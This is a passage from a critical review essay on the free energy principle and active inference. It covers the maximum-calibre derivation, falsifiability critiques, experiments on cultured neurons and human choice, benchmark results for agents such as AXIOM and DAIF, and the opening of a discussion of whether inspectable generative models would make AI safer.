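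For their derivation of the free energy principle, Beck and Ramstead use *maximum calibre*, a method due to the physicist Edwin Jaynes. It starts from a probability distribution p over all the paths a system could take, which stands for the laws of physics. The physicist adds constraints, here facts about how an object's boundary behaves on average, and looks for the distribution q that satisfies them while departing as little as possible from p. The answer has the form

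q(path) ∝ p(path) × exp(−∫ λ(t) f dt)

where f is the constrained quantity and λ sets how hard the constraint has to push.

Suppose you start by assuming that a particle is equally likely to hop one step left or right, then learn that it moves half a step to the right per hop on average. Maximum calibre gives each hop a 3/4 probability of going right, independently of the others. A particle that repeatedly went right, right, right, left would have the same average, but choosing that pattern would assume much more than you know. The method minimises a quantity that has the mathematical form of a free energy.

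This derivation doesn't require a system to have a steady state or to visit all of its typical states over the long run. It can therefore handle a flame burning along a fuse, which critics had cited as a thing without a blanket because matter passes through it. Beck and Ramstead treat the boundary as the moving point between burnt and unburnt fuse, and require the temperature there to equal the ignition temperature. The equations then produce a heat source that moves with the boundary.

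The distribution p still has to supply the physics, though. The distribution q describes how the whole system moves and belongs to whoever is describing the system, so its role differs from that of the belief in the bead example. We would not say that the hopping particle believes it will go right. Maximum calibre shows why a physicist with limited information should minimise a free energy, but saying that the object does a similar calculation is a further interpretation.

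Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that a blanket indicates only "a possible partitioning of the system". At any moment, every microscopic element has one. To pick out the boundaries that matter, they favour those that make the overall motion simplest to describe. Their algorithm then correctly labelled the parts of a simulated cell, a burning fuse and a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging steel balls). This is more modest than a theory of everything that exists, but it can be tested, since the algorithm could have got the labels wrong.

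### Could anything count against it?

Critics say the principle itself lacks that possibility. Raja and colleagues (2021) call the usual procedure the "Markov blanket trick". As Pearson describes the charge, a theorist who imposes a blanket after the fact can redescribe any dynamics as inference, which makes the claims hard to falsify. Pearson kept the flow of chemicals as the main definition of the boundary partly because switching to whichever variable gave the best result would have been an example of the trick.

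A related charge is that the theory mistakes the map for the territory by attributing the scientist's statistical model to the object. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the scientist's model and the object's are distinct, and that the scientist is mapping something that itself behaves like a map. They add that anything that estimates the parameters of a probability distribution is, by definition, doing a form of Bayesian inference.

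The reply shows that the theory is consistent, but it defines "inference" so broadly that the beads still count as performing it. The same paper says that the mathematics formalises the truism that systems, on average, do what they do on average. A truism can't be refuted, but for the same reason it can't explain why an animal does one thing rather than another.

Evidence can still count against more specific claims, such as the claim that a particular boundary separates the inside of one of Pearson's spots from the outside.

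### A law, a language or an analogy

A "physics of intelligence" could mean a law that intelligent things obey. Laws of physics rule things out, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines. The steady-state derivation gives a theorem only about systems that meet its conditions, and anything with a useful memory seems not to meet them. The path-based version covers far more systems but rules out correspondingly less. Neither implies that whatever persists gathers evidence in a sense that would distinguish an animal from a spring.

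The phrase could also be an analogy. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) notes that the theory's "free energy" takes its name from physics but is not a physical free energy. For the beads, the two are closely related, since the surprisal of their positions equals the energy of the springs divided by the temperature, plus a constant. But when a chess player sees an unexpected move, its surprisal depends on a model of the opponent and could not be measured as heat or work.

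The free energy principle is most defensible as a modelling language. De Vries calls it a least-action principle, and the comparison with mechanics is partly fair, because physicists also can't predict anything from the principle of least action until they supply a *Lagrangian*, a formula for the energies involved. But in mechanics one short formula covers every planet and moon. Users of the free energy principle have to write a new generative model for each creature and often for each task, and most of the explanation comes from those models.

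*A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, treats Markov blankets and active inference only as redescriptions of systems whose agency comes from how their processes sustain, measure and control one another. On that view, the physics applies equally to beads and squirrels, so finding out what makes a squirrel intelligent requires studying squirrels.

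## Do living neurons and people behave this way?

Researchers have looked for evidence maximisation in dishes of rat neurons, in human neurons wired to a video game and in people playing for small rewards. Their models often fit the data well, but this supports the theory less than it might seem, because almost any sensible behaviour is optimal under some set of beliefs and preferences.

### The complete class theorem

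Suppose an animal knows that food is on its left or its right, and gets a cue that is right eight times in ten. It could follow any of four rules:

| Rule | Success if food is on the left | Success if food is on the right | Best rule if the prior for "left" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1 | 0 | above 0.8 |
| Always go right | 0 | 1 | below 0.2 |
| Follow the cue | 0.8 | 0.8 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
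| Go against the cue | 0.2 | 0.2 | never |

Going against the cue is never best for an animal that wants the food and knows how reliable the cue is. But it can be best for an animal that wants to avoid the food, or for one that thinks the cue is usually wrong.

The *complete class theorem* of statistical decision theory generalises this example. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Under mild conditions, every admissible rule is the best one for some prior, or a limit of such rules. A researcher who chooses the prior and the preferences after watching an animal will therefore nearly always find a pair that fits its behaviour. This is one reason critics say that nothing could refute the free energy principle.

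A test has to limit that freedom. The researcher can fix the model before looking at the data it should predict, or compare it with a rival on the same data. A model with a fixed form can fail to fit the data. For example, *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) fitted three active inference models to choices simulated with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running value for each action, and none fitted well.

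A model can fit an agent's choices and still be wrong about the mechanism that produced them. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted a Q-learning model to the choices of a simulated Bayesian agent. The fit suggested that the agent learned more from good news than from bad, and more from evidence that confirmed its choices, although it had neither bias. A Bayesian learner changes its estimates less as it accumulates observations, and this slowdown can look like bias when the fitted model has constant learning rates.

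### Rat neurons that separate two signals

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, came closest to fixing a model in advance. They grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. Two hidden signals, or sources, switched on or off at random every second, but the cells received only mixtures of them. Separating the sources is like following one voice at a noisy party. Sixteen electrodes each copied source 1 with a probability of 75 per cent and source 2 otherwise, and another sixteen did the reverse.

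In each session, the cultures received the same sequence of 256 patterns, then rested for about four minutes. Training took 100 sessions, or about 14 hours. The researchers ran 30 such experiments on 21 untreated cultures. Some cells came to fire more when source 1 was on, and others when source 2 was on. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in synaptic learning weakened this effect.

The researchers averaged the responses of the cells that preferred each source and modelled the two averages with a simple network. The network's equations have the same form as those for free energy minimisation in a small POMDP. Its activity corresponds to a belief about whether each source is on, its connection strengths to beliefs about how the sources affect the electrodes, and its firing thresholds to the prior probability that a source is on.

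Isomura and colleagues estimated the thresholds and initial connection strengths from sessions 1 to 10, then ran the model forward without using further recordings. They report an error of less than 4 per cent in the connection strengths, and say the model predicted more than 80 per cent of the responses in session 100.

The 4 per cent error is less impressive than it looks. Nobody measured the synapses, and the "observed" strengths, like the predicted ones, come from the model's formula. The formula depends on how often each electrode delivers a pulse when the cells respond. This frequency is about 0.5 for cells that ignore the sources, and 0.875 or 0.625, depending on the electrode, for cells that follow their source perfectly. If the cells had moved 40 per cent of the way from ignoring the sources to following them perfectly, predicting no learning would give an error of only about 5 per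 cent on the same measure.

The forecast was also not entirely blind, because the researchers used all 100 sessions to sort the cells by preference, and most of the untreated recordings came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015).

They also treated six cultures with bicuculline, which makes neurons more excitable, and seven with diazepam, which makes them less excitable. Both groups became less selective than untreated cultures. The model also became less selective when its prior for a source being on was 0.8 or 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5. This supports the idea that firing thresholds act as priors, but many other theories would also predict that neurons learn badly when they fire too much or too little.

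The main rival explanation is ordinary synaptic plasticity. The model's learning rule has two terms: a Hebbian term, which strengthens a connection when input and response coincide, and a "homeostatic" term, which keeps the strengths in check. Someone could use this rule to make the same forecast without mentioning beliefs. Isomura and colleagues answer that a simple Hebbian rule can't separate the sources, and that the free energy principle is necessary to find the right balance between the two terms. That would make the principle useful for finding learning rules, but their main analysis doesn't test the forecast against rules that balance the terms differently.

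The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025) calls this the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. The result supports the theory of the brain, at least for a very simple task. It is little evidence for or against the physical principle, because a failed prediction would not have refuted it. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, which is why they tested predictions.

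### Neurons that play Pong

The rat cells could not affect their input, so the experiment tested inference and learning but not action. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) added action by connecting cultures of mouse or human neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells, and the location and rate of the pulses indicated the ball's position. Firing in two other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

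When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered a predictable burst at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses per second, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The cultures received no separate reward. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to avoid surprising input, the cultures should learn to hit the ball.

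Over 399 sessions of 20 minutes, only the mouse and human cultures with full feedback had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. The controls included dishes without cells, cultures that got no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by noise. The human cultures started out worse than the dishes without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start, but they ended up ahead of every control. The learning did not clearly last from one session to the next.

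A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures got the unpredictable stimulation, some got silence for the same length of time before the ball restarted, and others got no feedback, so the ball bounced and play went on. Only the first group improved over time, although the cultures that got silence did better than those that got no feedback.

The result for silence fits the theory poorly. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the cells' firing as a stand-in for average surprisal, and expected it to rise after unpredictable feedback. It did, but it rose even more after silence, although the cells learned less in that condition. They reply that the entropy inside a culture need not match the unpredictability of its input. If so, their measure cannot show that the cells learned by reducing surprisal. They describe the findings as supportive but "not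 conclusive".

The signals for a hit and a miss also differed in more than predictability. Kagan and colleagues note that high firing rates can strengthen connections, so the burst after a hit may have reinforced whatever the cells had just done. The NESS (2022), a science blog, interprets the experiment this way, as a crude form of reinforcement learning with the burst as the reward. A better test of the theory would use two signals of the same strength, rate and duration, only one of which the cells could predict.

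The published criticism was more about the wording than about whether the neurons had learned. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), a group of 30 researchers, objected to the claim that a single layer of cultured neurons could display "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a technical, deflationary sense. The original paper had defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that a thermostat also comes close to meeting. They conceded that they had left out some relevant earlier work, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

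Critics now make similar complaints about companies that want to build computers from brain organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of neurons. The neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca told Carl Zimmer (2025), of the *New York Times*, that the publicity was far ahead of the results.

The theory of the brain can also be checked against work on whole animals. The maze agent built by Van de Maele and colleagues in 2026 developed internal states that resemble cells in the frontal cortex of rodents doing the same task. Some states tracked progress towards the next goal wherever it was, and others responded to a particular goal in a particular place. The match is qualitative, and any system that stores the cycle of goals separately from their locations might develop similar states.

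### Active inference against RL in human choice

Researchers can fit active inference and RL models to the same human decisions. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, reanalysed four datasets from a popular experiment. A participant chooses between two options, each of which leads to its own second stage 70 per cent of the time and to the other option's second stage the rest of the time. The participant then chooses again and may get a reward or, in one version, avoid an electric shock. The chances of success change gradually, so it helps to keep checking neglected options.

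The RL model combined planning with simple repetition of whatever had worked before. The researchers compared the models using two scores, AIC and BIC, which both penalise extra parameters but to different degrees. The table gives the estimated share of people whom active inference describes better:

| Data set | People | Share by AIC | Share by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
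| Spaceship | 21 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Online | 197 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 0.50 and 0.41 | 0.66 and 0.65 |

Active inference was clearly the best model of the data from 45 of the 278 people. These participants had received especially thorough instructions and planned more than the others. For the rest, which model is best depends on the score used to compare them.

Even where the active inference model clearly fit better than the RL model, curiosity may not be the reason. About half of all participants were sensitive to information gain, but the two models also differed in how they learned. The active inference model kept a probability distribution for each option and gradually gave less weight to old evidence, while the RL model kept a single number. Gijsen and colleagues think the distributions contributed to the better fit. In the two data sets where active inference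 fit better, its advantage was also more strongly correlated with how much a person planned (0.71 and 0.63) than with how they weighed reward against information (at most 0.45 in absolute value).

Another experiment tested the value that active inference places on variety. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* compared a model that maximises both expected utility and the entropy of outcomes with one that maximises expected utility alone. The model with entropy explained more of the variance in choices for 21 of 24 people, but the average difference was small, at 81 per cent against 78 per cent. A reinforcement learning model with an entropy term might explain the choices equally well.

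In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had 25 people collect apples over 120 trials. One path always gave six apples. The other gave between zero and twelve, with more on high-reward trials than on low-reward ones. When participants could give a ranger one apple to learn which kind of trial it was, they usually did. Active inference fitted their choices better by BIC than two basic reinforcement learning models, one model-based and one model-free, meaning that it learns values without a model of the task.

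The RL models were a weak comparison because their listed parameters did not include an exploration bonus, and exploration affects how well RL fits human choices. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (2024) compared four exploration strategies in RL models of choices between two uncertain options, and a hybrid strategy fitted best under both learning rules tested. The apple experiment therefore supports active inference as a useful description of behaviour, but does not show that it describes people better than RL with a good exploration strategy.

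Zhang and colleagues also recorded brain activity through the scalp. When people chose a path, activity in part of the frontal cortex correlated with expected free energy. This would support the theory of the brain if that region computed expected free energy. But activity there also correlated strongly with expected reward, one component of expected free energy, so the recordings don't show which of the two the activity reflects.

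Asking the ranger does not separate curiosity from reward-seeking either. The uncertain path gave an average of 9.6 apples on generous trials and 2.4 on stingy ones. Without asking, either path is worth six apples on average. Someone who asks can take the uncertain path on generous trials and the other path on stingy ones, averaging 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying the ranger one apple. Once people know these payoffs, a pure reward maximiser would pay up to 1.8 apples for the answer. The ranger would therefore have to charge two apples to reveal who was paying out of curiosity.

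## How well do agents built on active inference perform?

Experiments on neurons and people test whether active inference describes existing behaviour. Engineers can also ask whether agents built on it outperform other agents. The strongest recent results come from simple video games, textbook control problems and simulated robots. In all of them, the agents start without pretraining.

### An agent that sees objects

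In May 2025, researchers at VERSES and three universities introduced AXIOM, an agent that learns simple video games from screen pixels. Earlier active inference agents usually relied on a model hand-written for one task. *AXIOM* (2025) describes how this agent builds its own model of each game from a few general assumptions about objects, without using neural networks.

The model has four parts. Each is a *mixture model*, which describes data as coming from a number of clusters. In a game with a ball and a paddle, they work like this:

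- The slot model groups pixels into objects. It represents each object as a blob with a position, a colour and a size.
- The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so whatever the agent learns about one red ball applies to every red ball.
- The transition model keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left, which all objects share.
- The recurrent model predicts which motion each object will follow next, and what reward will come. It bases this on the object's type, position and speed, the nearest other object, and the agent's action.

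All four parts grow as the agent plays. The agent calculates the log-probability density of each new event under every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if the highest value is below a fixed threshold. For the recurrent model the threshold is −10, so an event whose highest value is −4 joins an existing cluster, while an event at −15 starts a new one.

If the model only grew, the agent would store similar events separately. For example, after missing the ball at the left, middle and right of the screen, it would have three small clusters, each with a penalty attached. To combine such clusters, the agent uses a version of Bayesian model reduction. Every 500 frames, it considers up to 2,000 pairs of clusters in the recurrent model and merges a pair if the merged model predicts rewards and motions at least as well on data that the model itself generates. Merging the three misses gives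 one wide cluster along the bottom of the screen, so the agent expects a penalty even in places where it has never missed.

To choose an action, AXIOM simulates up to 512 sequences of 32 actions. It scores each sequence by the predicted reward plus 0.1 times the expected information gain about the recurrent model. The designers chose the 0.1 weight by hand. AXIOM then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

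### Ten games, 10,000 steps each

The same team designed the test, a set of ten games called Gameworld 10k. They generated the games with help from a large language model, and people can learn them within minutes. Each agent gets 10,000 steps per game. The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep RL systems known for learning from little data: BBF, which has no model of the world, and DreamerV3, which learns one. The table shows the total reward over the 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

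| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
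| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM has the highest average of the three systems in six games and ties for the highest in two. Its lead is very large in Gold and Hunt, but in Impact it is small compared with the variation between runs. According to the text of *AXIOM*, the agent does at least as well as both baselines in every game, but the scores for Cross and Drive contradict this. Both baselines improve with more practice, so the result reflects how quickly each system learns rather than what it can eventually achieve.

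Merging explains much of the success. Without it, the scores in Gold and Hunt fall by about three quarters, because the agent can't generalise from one place on the screen to another.

Information gain, the part of the agent's objective that makes it curious, most distinguishes active inference from reward maximisation, but it was not what made AXIOM good at these games. In eight of the ten games, AXIOM scored higher on average when the researchers removed information gain, and this simpler agent beat both baselines in nine. Most of the eight differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are. The researchers explain that the agent sought out informative situations that carried penalties. Information gain did help in Bounce.

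The benchmark also suits the agent. Its games consist of single-coloured objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, which AXIOM assumes from the start and BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn. The comparison therefore shows how much the right assumptions help, but it is weaker evidence of how AXIOM would perform where they fail. The team has released the code for the agent and the games, so outsiders can rerun the tests, but games designed by somebody else would provide better evidence.

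Another test changed the objects' shapes or colours halfway through a game. In Explode, AXIOM coped well with the new shapes. When the colours changed, it treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its performance dipped and then recovered. The researchers could prevent the dip by setting the agent in advance to rely on shape.

### Is AXIOM cheap to run?

The researchers call AXIOM "computationally cheap". This is true of its learning but not of its planning:

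| | Parameters (millions) | Model update per step | Planning per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3 to 1.6 | 18 ms | 252 to 534 ms |
| BBF | 6.5 | 135 ms | none |
| DreamerV3 | 420 | 221 ms | 823 ms |

AXIOM plans with 64 to 512 simulated sequences. At 512, the setting listed for the published scores, each step takes about 0.55 seconds, roughly four times as long as BBF needs. *AXIOM* reports that a full run takes about half an hour with either AXIOM or BBF, but 10,000 steps at 0.55 seconds each take about an hour and a half. AXIOM clearly needs less computing time than DreamerV3, but not less than BBF. It learns from fewer interactions than either baseline in most of the games.

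### Swinging up a pendulum

AXIOM's designers wrote its assumptions about objects by hand. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (November 2026), Nuijten and de Vries instead gave their agent a general-purpose neural network and let it learn everything about how its world behaves.

The experiments used four standard control problems. The agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, rock a car back and forth in a valley until it reaches the top of a hill, swing the tip of an acrobot (an arm with two links) above a line, or swing up a pole hanging from a cart and balance it. In each problem the agent observes between two and six noisy numbers. The reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, so the agent can't learn from rewards where to go until it has reached the goal once.

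The agent therefore needs to know what it doesn't know. Full Bayesian inference over a neural network is too expensive, so Nuijten and de Vries apply it only to the last layer. The earlier layers turn a state and an action into a list of features, φ, and the last layer predicts the next state as a weighted sum of them. The agent keeps a probability distribution over those weights. The information it expects to gain about them from a step then has a simple formula:

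information gain = (d/2) ln(1 + φᵀSφ), with S = (αI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹

Here d is the number of dimensions of the hidden state, Φ lists the features of every step so far, I is the identity matrix, and α sets how confident the agent is at the start. S shrinks in the directions that past data cover.

Suppose d and α are both 1 and there are two features. One action always has the features (1, 0) and another always has (0, 1). Before the agent has tried either, each would yield 0.35 nats of information (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). After nine tries of the first action, a tenth would yield only 0.05 nats, while the untried action would still yield 0.35. The agent can calculate these values without search or simulation of its future beliefs.

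The agent plans with the full objective from the June 2026 theorem, which in this model reduces to preference plus information gain because the noise is the same in every state. Unlike AXIOM, which picks the best of many guessed plans, this agent improves one or two. It begins with a tentative plan of 40 actions and simulates 16 futures, drawing the uncertain weights afresh for each. Every operation in the simulation is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the average score. It uses this to adjust the plan ten times, then takes one action and carries the rest of the plan over to the next step.

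### Results after ten episodes

Nuijten and de Vries compared the agent with several RL methods. PETS plans with a group of neural networks that each learn to predict what will happen. A second version adds a bonus for exploring where those networks disagree, with its size tuned for each problem. MBPO trains a policy partly on short simulations from a learned model, and SAC learns a policy from real experience only. Each method had ten runs of ten episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps. The table shows the share of the tenth episode that each method spent at the goal.

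| | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 75% | 38% | 21% | 89% |
| Same agent without epistemic terms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| PETS | 0% | 0% | 3% | 42% |
| PETS with tuned bonus | 27% | 33% | 13% | 42% |
| MBPO | 23% | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| SAC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Random actions | 3% | 32% | 3% | 5% |

The results for the pendulum and the cart-pole are strong. On the acrobot, the agent repeatedly swings the tip above the line but never learns to balance it there. The mountain car result is weak evidence of the agent's ability, because a car that gets past the top of the hill stays there unless it drives back, and random actions do almost as well as the agent.

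The results also depend on the measure. Nuijten and de Vries planned to count successful episodes, but switched to time at the goal after the runs because random actions meet the original criterion for the acrobot in most episodes. The change is sensible, and they report both measures. By the original measure, the agent's lead over PETS with the bonus is significant on the mountain car but not on the acrobot, where in an extended comparison the agent succeeded 20 times out of 20 and PETS with the bonus 18.

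The most informative comparison is with the same agent without its epistemic terms, since nothing else differs. On three problems, the agent without these terms spent none of its tenth episode at the goal, even though random actions sometimes reach it. The goal is more than 40 steps away, too far for any plan the agent can simulate to reach, so all its plans look equally good and it stays near its starting point. This agent visited 0.2 per cent of the acrobot's possible situations, counted on a grid, while the full agent visited 17 per cent.

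On the cart-pole, the agent scores 89 per cent with or without curiosity, because random movements swing the light pole upright in half of the episodes and the agent finds the goal without looking for it. PETS, which has no curiosity, scores 42 per cent. The agent beats it even without curiosity, so something else must explain the gap. The agent may do better because it retrains its model every 100 steps, or 30 to 50 times in all, whereas PETS retrains only after each episode. It also plans 40 steps ahead, against 25 for PETS. These advantages may explain some of its lead on the other problems too.

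Epistemic value seems to help when rewards are rare, as theories of exploration in RL would also predict. This may explain why curiosity helped here and hindered AXIOM. The Gameworld designers deliberately avoided games that are hard to explore, so an AXIOM agent that pursued only reward would find rewards anyway. When Nuijten and de Vries gave their agent rewards that rose steadily towards the goal, it no longer needed its epistemic terms. The full agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on the pendulum and 9 of 10 on the cart-pole, while the version without those terms succeeded in all 20. PETS succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 runs respectively, but the differences between PETS and the full agent were not statistically significant.

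### The exploration weight that remains

Nuijten and de Vries give the agent the reward function, which it turns into a prior preference over observations. The agent therefore has to learn where its goals are and how to reach them, but not what they are. PETS and MBPO get the same function, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that an active inference agent can do without a designer's rewards.

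Nuijten and de Vries also write that their agent has no exploration weight to choose, but they acknowledge that the scale of the preference has the same effect. At the scale they use, a step at the goal is worth about 7 nats more than a step elsewhere. They also tested a preference ten times weaker, with six runs on each of three problems. The agent succeeded in only four of the six runs on the pendulum and two of the six on the cart-pole. In the other runs on those two problems, it kept exploring instead of staying at the goal.

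The scale doesn't need to be set very precisely. Every scale they tested from the one they used up to one ten times stronger worked in every run on all three problems. The best bonus for PETS, by contrast, was 10 on the pendulum, 1 on the mountain car, 0.1 on the acrobot and zero on the cart-pole. They don't expect a single scale to work everywhere, because information gain grows with the number of dimensions in the model and the preference doesn't.

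### Active inference inside an RL algorithm

Distributional active inference (DAIF), an algorithm that Akgül and colleagues published in January 2026, uses ideas from active inference but does not learn a model of the world. It builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how likely each possible total reward is after an action, not just the average. For example, an action that always earns 5 has the same average as one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, but a different distribution. DAIF estimates these distributions through a compressed representation that can treat similar situations alike, and it tracks how uncertain the estimates are.

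The researchers tested it on 19 simulated robot tasks. Some used soft robots that climb stairs or catch falling boxes, others used animal-like and humanoid bodies, and five required the agent to work from images. They ranked the methods in every run, with 1 as the best:

| Tasks | Number | DAIF, average rank | Best rival, average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots | 7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Animal-like and humanoid bodies | 7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
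| Control from images | 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

These ranks are for the final reward, and DAIF also led on speed of learning. It had the highest average final reward on 12 of the 19 tasks. One of its largest gains over DTD3, an otherwise identical algorithm without the active inference component, was in making a simulated dog run, where it scored 382 against 260. DAIF took about 12 per cent more computing time than DTD3. After a million steps, it scored higher than DreamerV3 on three of the five image tasks and about the same on the other two.

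These results are the broadest of the three sets, but they are the weakest evidence for active inference as such. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that DAIF has no explicit expected free energy and doesn't separate epistemic value from reward. They got the best results by adding random noise to the agent's actions, a standard RL technique, and they attribute the rest of its exploration to the uncertainty in its estimates. DAIF shows that active inference can be a source of improvements to RL, but not that it can replace RL.

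### Beside models trained at scale

All these agents compete with systems that also start with no knowledge. Frontier AI models start with prior knowledge, and they have recently become good at exploration. One measure of this is ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that inspired the three-ball experiment by Friston and colleagues. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 per cent on the standard setup.

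AXIOM, DAIF and the pendulum agent were tested on other tasks, so their results can't be compared directly with these scores. The rise in scores still counts against one argument for active inference, that agents can explore unfamiliar worlds only with an explicit generative model and a built-in value for information. If that were true, models trained on text and reward should have stayed near 1 per cent, but they improved within eight months. Active inference researchers spent the same period working on grid, pendulum and cart tasks.

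Efficiency is a better argument, but its strength depends on what one counts. AXIOM learns a game in 10,000 steps on a single graphics processor. A frontier model may need far fewer steps in a new game, but only after training on an enormous amount of text and many other tasks. For someone who needs a small controller for one machine, AXIOM could be much cheaper. If one model has to handle thousands of tasks, the cost of pretraining is spread over all of them. AXIOM also starts with its designers' knowledge that games contain objects, and none of its efficiency figures include the work of building that in.

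### What de Vries's "largely unvalidated" covers

De Vries wrote in March 2026 that the engineering case for active inference "remains largely unvalidated". He was referring to three advantages: an agent can act on whatever beliefs it has when time runs out, it explores in a principled way, and its performance declines gradually as resources shrink. Researchers had shown these in small experiments, but not in large physical systems working in real time.

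The November experiments strengthen the case for exploration, though only in simulation. They also suggest that the agent may be able to act under time pressure. With five planning adjustments per step instead of ten, it still solved the pendulum and the mountain car in all three of Nuijten and de Vries's runs, and each episode took about 28 per cent less time. The experiments don't test what happens when a sensor fails or power runs low.

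Neither the November agent nor AXIOM tests the architecture that de Vries recommends. He argues that a robot should use one kind of calculation, message passing on a factor graph, for perception, learning, planning and control, whereas a typical RL robot combines several. The November agent trains its neural networks by one method, updates the last layer by another and plans by a third. AXIOM uses similar updates in all its mixture models but adds rules for growing and merging them, and a separate planner. So far, the agents with the best results combine different methods, much as RL agents do.

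### What stands in the way of larger tasks

Planning takes a lot of computation because expected free energy depends partly on the information the agent has. That information changes with every observation, so a stored value would soon be out of date, whereas an ordinary RL agent can work out the value of a situation once and reuse it. AXIOM and the November agent therefore plan afresh at every step. AXIOM's planning time rises in proportion to the number of sequences it considers, and the November agent can't take account of goals more than 40 steps away. DAIF avoids the problem by learning values as RL does, but then needs far more experience.

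One way to reach distant goals is a hierarchy, in which each higher level sets subgoals for the level below. Higher levels make few decisions, however, so they have little to learn from. If each subgoal takes the level below 20 steps, an episode of 400 steps gives the second level 20 decisions and a third level only one. In preliminary tests by Nuijten and de Vries, a third level had learned nothing useful after 100 episodes.

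Learning representations is a harder problem. AXIOM can treat an object as a coloured blob because Gameworld draws its objects that way. AXIOM's designers hope to move on to Atari games and Minecraft, and would like the agent to discover its basic assumptions for itself. The November agent learns its own features, but it tracks uncertainty only in its last layer, so it can be confident about a prediction based on bad features. Its model also assumes that the world changes smoothly. When Nuijten and de Vries put walls near the cart, neither their agent nor any of the other methods succeeded in any of six runs. Collisions made up 18 per cent of the data but caused 62 per cent of the error in the cart's predicted speed.

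Slow learning adds to the difficulty. The November agent updates its model only every 100 steps, when it retrains on all its past data. A robot whose wheel came loose might go on planning for up to 99 more steps as though nothing had happened. The mathematics would allow the last layer to learn after every observation, and Nuijten and de Vries say this is the first change they would make.

The remaining obstacles are immature software and a shortage of engineers with the right skills. De Vries considers RxInfer the most mature open-source software for building such agents, but says it lacks the robustness, documentation and support that engineers expect of a production tool. Few engineers know probabilistic inference, factor graphs and real-time embedded systems, and people entering the field come mainly from theoretical neuroscience, philosophy and mathematical physics. VERSES, which published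 AXIOM's code, was one of the few companies that employed people to do this work, but it has ended its research.

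## Would an evidence-maximising AI be safer than a reward-trained one?

Supporters of active inference expect it to make AI safer as well as more capable. They argue that people could read such an agent's beliefs and goals, and that the agent would try to find out what people want. These arguments rest mostly on mathematics and small simulations, because nobody has yet built an active inference agent powerful enough to be dangerous. Powerful reward-trained models already exist, and there is now some evidence about what they learn to seek.

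### Beliefs that people can inspect

In the white paper, Friston and colleagues describe most current AI systems as "black boxes". They argue that an agent with an explicit generative model would be easier to audit, because investigators could query its beliefs and trace how it reached a conclusion. Each belief would come with a measure of confidence. The agent would also be curious about its users and ask them questions.

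The white paper reports no experiments on any of this. Its roadmap set a two-year timeframe for "sympathetic" AI that recognises its users' dispositions.

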